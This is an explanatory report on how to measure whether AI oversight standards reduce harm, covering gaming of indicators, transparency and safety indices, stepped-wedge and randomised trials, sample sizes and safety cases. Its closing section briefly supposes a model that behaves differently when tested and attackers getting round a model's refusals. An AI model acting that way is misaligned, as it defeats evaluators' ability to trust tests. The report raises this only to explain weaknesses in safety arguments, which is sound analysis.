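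Having a second assessor repeat a tenth of the cases to check agreement adds about a tenth to the assessors' work, plus the time to write and revise the rulebook. The second assessor must work without seeing the first one's answers. In *A pragmatic classification framework*, one human and a language model agreed perfectly, but the researchers set the result aside because one set of labels might have influenced the other. High agreement also doesn't prove the answers are right, since two assessors with the same training can make the same mistake.

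### When a measure becomes a target

If the ministry publishes these indicators or links funding to them, hospitals will try to improve their numbers, and some will do so without protecting anyone. Reviewers who learn what planted errors look like may watch for those and neglect the rest. To prevent this, outsiders should plant the errors without warning and base them on varied real failures. At three minutes a case, 500 planted errors would take 25 hours of reviewers' time, in addition to preparation time. If reviewers miss a planted error, someone must remove it before it affects a patient or applicant.

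Penalties for high incident counts are especially likely to backfire, because an institution's easiest response is to report fewer incidents. A regulator would do better to reward institutions for finding their own incidents and penalise them for hiding incidents that others find. Wei and Heim list enforcement and the anonymity of reporters among seven features that designers of a reporting system have to decide on. Anonymity protects a nurse who reports a mistake, but it makes it harder for investigators to ask her what happened.

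An institution can also lower its reported harm rate by counting more events as decisions. If a hospital starts to count every automatic appointment reminder as an AI-assisted decision, its harms per 100,000 decisions will fall without any change in patient care. Publishing a separate rate for each use would prevent this, but each rate would be based on even fewer events.

Some gaming will go undetected, as some tax evasion does despite audits. An indicator can still be useful if cheating takes more effort than doing the work, which is more likely when an outsider collects the data. Self-reported figures are cheaper to collect, but they give the least honest institutions an advantage.

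### What existing schemes measure

The best-known international scheme comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 launched in 2023. Organisations voluntarily describe how they follow its code of conduct for advanced AI, and the OECD publishes their reports. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the first 24 reports. They ran from 9 to 60 pages, and most didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results.

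The OECD introduced a simpler form in May 2026, with tick-boxes beside some of the written answers, which makes practices easier to count. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026), and the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* draws on the 31 reports that arrived from June to September. Of those 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of the 26 report specific ways of identifying the risks, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. These are counts of self-reported activity, so they can't be used to compare how well organisations' assessments catch problems.

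*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they make public. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures disclosure, so IBM's score shows that it is unusually open, not that its models do less harm. Developers can earn some points by stating that they don't have a figure, such as their energy use, and naming the company that does.

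The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were stricter. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, and companies that do so tend to score considerably higher. Companies did stop disclosing some information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. A ministry that revised its indicators this heavily would have to use both the old and new versions for a year, nearly doubling the work, or give up measuring the trend.

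The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines disclosure with activity. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine AI companies in six areas, using public material and a company survey. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. The experts' evidence included benchmark results, which show how models behave in tests, but the overall grade does not measure harm to people.

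The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first with a C+. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, scoring 2.28 when a C+ required 2.3. If one of the seven experts had graded OpenAI a step higher in every area, it would have kept its C+. The experts choose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely they agreed. Publishing the grades without names would let outsiders check, though some experts might then grade more cautiously.

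Stanford HAI's chapter covers all three kinds of evidence: disclosure through developers' published test results, activity through the business survey, and outcomes through the incident databases. The incident counts come closest to measuring harm, but they lack a denominator and a detection rate. Stanford HAI acknowledges that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability.

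| Scheme | Latest edition | Who it covers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reports | June to September 2026 | 31 organisations that volunteered | Activity, as the organisations describe it |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | December 2025 | 13 developers | Disclosure |
| *AI Safety Index* | July 2026 | 9 developers | Disclosure and activity, graded by experts |
| AI Index, responsible AI chapter | 2026 | Developers, surveyed businesses and reported incidents | Disclosure, activity and uncorrected incident counts |

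None of the four schemes gives figures for any of the eight indicators. The radiology registry Assess-AI comes closer because it has rates of agreement between AI and radiologists. The US federal inventory could supply some of the figures on withdrawals if agencies filled in the blank entries and explained each change of label.

The Hiroshima form would be an easy place to start. Bogen and colleagues recommend adding quantitative measures to it, and the OECD could begin by asking what share of planted errors an organisation's reviewers caught in the past year. Most organisations probably couldn't answer yet, so the form should offer "not tested" as an answer. Readers could then tell an organisation that hasn't run the test from one that doesn't want to publish its result.

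## What study would show that the standard causes better outcomes?

Even if organisations published these figures and those that followed the recommended practices reported less harm, a health ministry couldn't conclude that the practices were responsible. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, describes the usual governance measures for clinical AI, such as local testing and rules for suspending a tool, as propositions, not "a validated checklist". *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025) concludes that researchers still need to evaluate practices such as ethics boards and algorithmic audits. No published trial appears to have tested a whole package of AI governance, though several have tested something close to one part of it.

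### Why adopters are a poor comparison

Careful institutions tend to adopt standards first. US workplaces that sought safety certificates, for example, already had fewer injuries than others. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals using AI were more likely to be large, belong to a hospital chain and have high operating margins. Hospitals that adopt strict oversight early probably differ from the rest in similar ways.

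Adopting the standard also changes what staff report. In August 2026, the patient safety organisation ECRI extended its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital that joins may record more errors even if it makes no more than before. Vendors also keep changing the models.

Suppose a hospital adopts new oversight practices in the same month that its vendor improves the model. The better model cuts serious harm from 100 to 80 cases per 100,000 decisions, and the practices prevent none. But staff now report 75% of cases instead of 40%, so recorded harm rises by 50%, from 40 to 60 cases per 100,000 decisions, even though actual harm fell by a fifth.

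Real before-and-after studies have a similar problem. In a study of more than 51,000 patients at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals, AI screening for opioid problems was associated with 47% lower odds of readmission within 30 days. *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management* warns against treating this as the tool's effect, because the study didn't fully control for other changes over time.

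### Introducing the practices in random order

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually adopts the practice, each at a randomly assigned time. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* describes one at ten hospitals. Specialist teams reviewed antibiotic prescriptions at discharge and gave feedback, a practice that resembles AI oversight. All ten hospitals began with 24 weeks of usual care, and then every two weeks one more hospital started the reviews, in random order.

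A state could do the same with 20 benefit offices that use AI to flag suspicious claims. Each month, two more offices would start checking a random sample of claims, recording their reasons for each decision and pausing the tool if errors passed a limit. Comparing offices that had started with offices that hadn't, in the same month, would estimate the average effect of these three practices together. A software update that reached every office at once would affect both groups.

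The main weakness is that sites that start late have little time to show a result. In the antibiotic trial, the last hospital had only two weeks under the new practice. A monitoring team could hardly notice a drifting model in that time, let alone fix it. Offices waiting to start may also copy those that have already started.

The AI trials that use this design mostly test tools. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* is the plan for a Brazilian trial in which whole cities switch to AI-assisted X-ray reading. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* describes a trial in Wisconsin of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations. That trial had a detailed plan for governance and monitoring, but it varied only access to the software, so it can't isolate the effect of the governance.

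### Randomising within one institution

An institution can also randomly assign review methods to its own cases or reviewers. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that 105,934 women received either the standard reading by two radiologists or a reading in which AI chose whether one or two radiologists would read each scan. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening had not detected and that appeared before the next round.

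There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper limit of 18% met that test. The trial therefore shows that having humans do less of the reading, as directed by AI, was about as safe as having them do more, but not that it was safer.

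An employer could randomly assign job applications to a one-minute or a ten-minute review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) recommends including recruiters who work without AI, and measuring whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

A study is more credible when the organization being studied doesn't control the outcome data. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial of 4,681 cases at a US child protection agency, randomizing whether social workers could consult an algorithm's risk score before choosing which families to investigate. They measured harm using hospital records, which the agency didn't control. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose social workers could consult the score.

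Randomising case by case can mislead, because reviewers change with experience. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with this. Suppose a reviewer gets 5% of cases wrong without AI, 3% wrong on the first day with it, and 6% wrong after six months of trusting it. The tool first lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points, but habit then raises it by 3, so a short trial would support adopting a tool that eventually leaves the error rate 1 point higher than without AI.

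A reviewer who switches between AI and no AI from case to case also carries habits from one to the other, which makes the two harder to compare. To avoid this, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising reviewers instead of cases. Some reviewers always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. How well reviewers work after they stop shows whether they have lost the skill to work without the AI.

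Even a well-run trial inside one company may not show how much harm human oversight prevents. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers at Alibaba, a Chinese online retailer. Nearly half supervised an AI agent that handled simple chats, and the rest handled every chat themselves. When a supervisor took over after a technical failure, service quality held up, but takeovers worked less well when the customer was already angry. No group had the agent without supervision, so the trial couldn't measure how much damage the supervisors prevented.

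### Laws and cut-offs

Nobody can randomise a national law, but laws take effect at different times in different places. When Connecticut employers have to start giving notices about hiring tools in October 2027, researchers could use the difference-in-differences method from the safety certificate studies to compare Connecticut with states that have no such rule. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used the same method to estimate the average effect of adopting AI tools among software developers who started using them in different months.

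*Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions* (Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues, 2025) warns that the classical difference-in-differences method can give biased answers when a policy's effect changes over time. Suppose state A's law cuts wrongful rejections by one percentage point in 2028 and by another in 2029. State B's identical law starts in 2029 and also cuts them by one point that year. Because rejections fall equally in both states in 2029, an analysis that uses A as the comparison for B will show no effect from B's law. Researchers can avoid this by comparing B only with states that have not yet passed the law.

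Changing models are a bigger problem for studies of AI laws. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between generations of models. If New York employers moved to newer models soon after Local Law 144 took effect, a before-and-after study could wrongly attribute the resulting change in bias to the law, whether bias rose or fell. No causal evaluation of that law appears to exist.

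Researchers can also compare cases just above and below a legal threshold. Suppose a law requires a caseworker to review any benefit cut of €200 a month or more that an AI proposes. Proposed cuts of €195 and €205 are much alike, so a jump in wrongful cuts just below the threshold would show what review prevents. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites studies that have used thresholds this way. The result applies only near the threshold, so it wouldn't show what review does for a €1,000 cut. It also becomes unreliable if the agency starts proposing cuts of €199 to avoid review. New York's RAISE Act has a revenue threshold, but too few AI developers are close to it for a useful comparison.

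### Planting errors without warning

Unannounced tests with planted errors give the quickest results. A benefits agency could slip fictitious claims with known errors into caseworkers' queues and randomly assign some teams a new review method. The difference in catch rates would show how the method affects error detection in ordinary working conditions. The main weakness of these tests is that they don't measure harm.

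Tests that participants know about are easier to find. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) randomly gave some participants AI advice on 12 court cases with known answers, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Participants knew it was a simulation, and a clerk with 200 real cases waiting may check less carefully than they did. Staff should therefore know that their employer plants errors, but not when.

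### How many cases it takes

Suppose a trial aims to detect a halving of serious harm, from 1 in 1,000 cases to 1 in 2,000. With the formula and error rates used earlier for the sepsis tool, each arm (each of the groups under comparison) needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995] / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000 cases

This assumes that every case is independent, but patients in one hospital share its staff, equipment and habits. The intra-site correlation measures how alike they are. If each site contributes 1,000 cases and the correlation is 0.001, the trial has to multiply its sample by the design effect:

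1 + (1,000 − 1) × 0.001 ≈ 2

A simple trial that assigns half the sites to the practices now needs about 94,000 cases per arm, or 94 sites with 1,000 cases each. With 10,000 cases per site, it would still need 52 sites per arm, and no number of cases per site would bring that below 47.

Halving is also optimistic, given how little many comparable practices achieved in surgery and workplace safety. To detect a reduction of a quarter, the trial would need about 440 sites per arm, with 1,000 cases at each site. If AI-supported reading really reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group to detect it reliably, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

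### When a quicker measure can stand in for harm

A study can be smaller if it measures a more common outcome, such as whether reviewers catch planted errors. If a new method raises the share they catch from 40% to 60%, about 95 planted errors per arm would be enough to detect the increase, before any allowance for clustering.

An intermediate measure can improve without a matching fall in harm. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that brief reminders cut potentially harmful choices by AI models from 16.6% to 10.1%. The models were responding to prepared instructions, and the study didn't measure injuries to patients. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists with AI support in MASAI found 29% more cancers at screening, but the fall in interval cancers was smaller and could have been due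 to chance.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a later version of the same AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, up from 87.1% with an earlier version. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%.

A catch rate can stand in for harm only after several large trials have measured both and shown that practices which raise the catch rate more also reduce harm more. Finding fewer injuries at hospitals with high catch rates isn't enough, because careful hospitals will tend to have both. The trials also have to rule out side effects that the catch rate doesn't measure. For example, a review method could catch more wrong sepsis alerts but delay every correct one by an hour. Evidence from sepsis alerts wouldn't justify using catch rates as a stand-in for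 harm in hiring.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Unless the criteria are fixed beforehand, supporters can call almost any result promising. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real trial's sponsors would have to defend their own. A result is "reliably" above or below a threshold if its whole 95% confidence interval is on that side.

| Part of the test | Success | Failure | No answer |
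|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | Agreement between independent assessors is reliably above a kappa of 0.6 | Reliably below 0.6 | The interval includes 0.6 |
| Feasible | Reliably more than 80% of ordinary sites keep up the practices for a year within budget | Reliably fewer than 80% | The interval includes 80%, or only volunteers took part |
| Verifiable | Outsiders can reconstruct reliably more than 90% of sampled decisions | Reliably fewer than 90% | The interval includes 90%, or the sites chose the sample |
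| Effective | Serious harm is reliably lower | No reliable reduction, and the interval rules out a reduction of a quarter or more | The interval includes both no change and a reduction of a quarter |

The last row is hard to meet. If a trial with 94 sites per arm found exactly equal harm in both, its interval would run from about a third less harm to half more. That would rule out a halving of harm but not a reduction of a quarter, so the trial would count as "no answer". Sponsors who want to recognise failure have to pay for a larger trial than they would need to detect only a big success.

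The trial should count harm among everyone who could have benefited from the AI, including people who went without it because of the standard. If a tool like the one Grimon and Mills studied would prevent 21 of an agency's 100 injury admissions a year, a six-month approval process would lead to about ten admissions that the tool would have prevented. A count limited to AI-assisted decisions would miss them. To be worth the delay, the safeguards have to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

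Sponsors should also limit how much staff time the standard can take per harm prevented. If review takes three minutes per case and halves the rate of serious harm from 1 in 1,000 cases, staff spend 100 hours reviewing 2,000 cases to prevent one harm. That time is well spent if the harm is a death and the hours would otherwise go to paperwork, but it may not be if they would otherwise go to treating other patients.

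### Changing models and withheld safeguards

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* argues that conventional trials are too slow and rigid for AI that keeps changing. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and reported its results on interval cancers in early 2026, by which time a newer version of its AI was available. But some trials are much faster. Alibaba's experiment had a 17-day treatment period, because customer ratings arrive almost at once.

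The best reply is to test the practice across model versions. If both arms receive the same updates, the difference between them still measures what the practice adds, and researchers can report it separately for each version. They need to record which version handled each case. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), for example, couldn't separate the effect of its settings from changes over time, because its repeat tests came about five months after the originals, on a model that the supplier could have changed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the version where possible and checking whether people in the control group are using AI on their own. But when an update greatly reduces the error rate, the effect of human review may reverse, so researchers have to test again.

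A more serious worry is that a trial withholds safeguards from people who need them. This would rule out a trial of safeguards known to work. For example, nobody should randomise a check that a laboratory and a sepsis tool use the same units. But the benefit of most oversight practices is uncertain, and they can do harm by adding errors or delay. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* makes a similar point about safety-critical software at NASA: aviation software has a good record, but little is known about whether its standards work. Graydon describes relying on such a standard without collecting data as an unplanned experiment.

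Few ministries can train every hospital in the same month, so some hospitals would have to wait even without a stepped-wedge trial. The trial would set the order by lottery, which is at least as fair as letting the best-connected hospitals go first. The waiting hospitals should keep all the protections they already have, and an independent committee should be able to end the wait early if the results are clear.

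### Disasters too rare to count

Trials can't settle whether a standard prevents catastrophes, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. If the risk were one in a million uses, a trial would need about 47 million uses in each group to detect that the standard had halved it, and it would be unethical to wait for the disasters to accumulate. Even three million uses without a disaster would only support 95% confidence that the risk was below one in a million, and only if future uses resembled past ones.

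The usual alternative is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include it in their safety frameworks. For the weapon example, the main claim might be that the model gives a novice no meaningful help. To support it, the developer could argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that attackers can't easily get round the refusals, and that staff will notice and stop anyone who does. The developer needs separate evidence for each of these supporting claims, and a critic can challenge the weakest one.

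A safety case can be persuasive but wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the safety case serves only to approve a decision the organisation has already made. They also criticise AI safety cases that argue mainly from tests just before release. Aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not only because they passed a final test. An AI developer has a weaker argument if it relies on tests that found no problem, particularly if the model might behave differently when tested.

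Experiments can still check some steps in a safety case. If the case assumes that staff will respond to an alarm within ten minutes, an outside tester can trigger one at three in the morning. If nobody responds for an hour, the assumption is false, and the developer should have to restrict the system until it has repaired the argument. A response within ten minutes would support that one step, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe would still require judgement.
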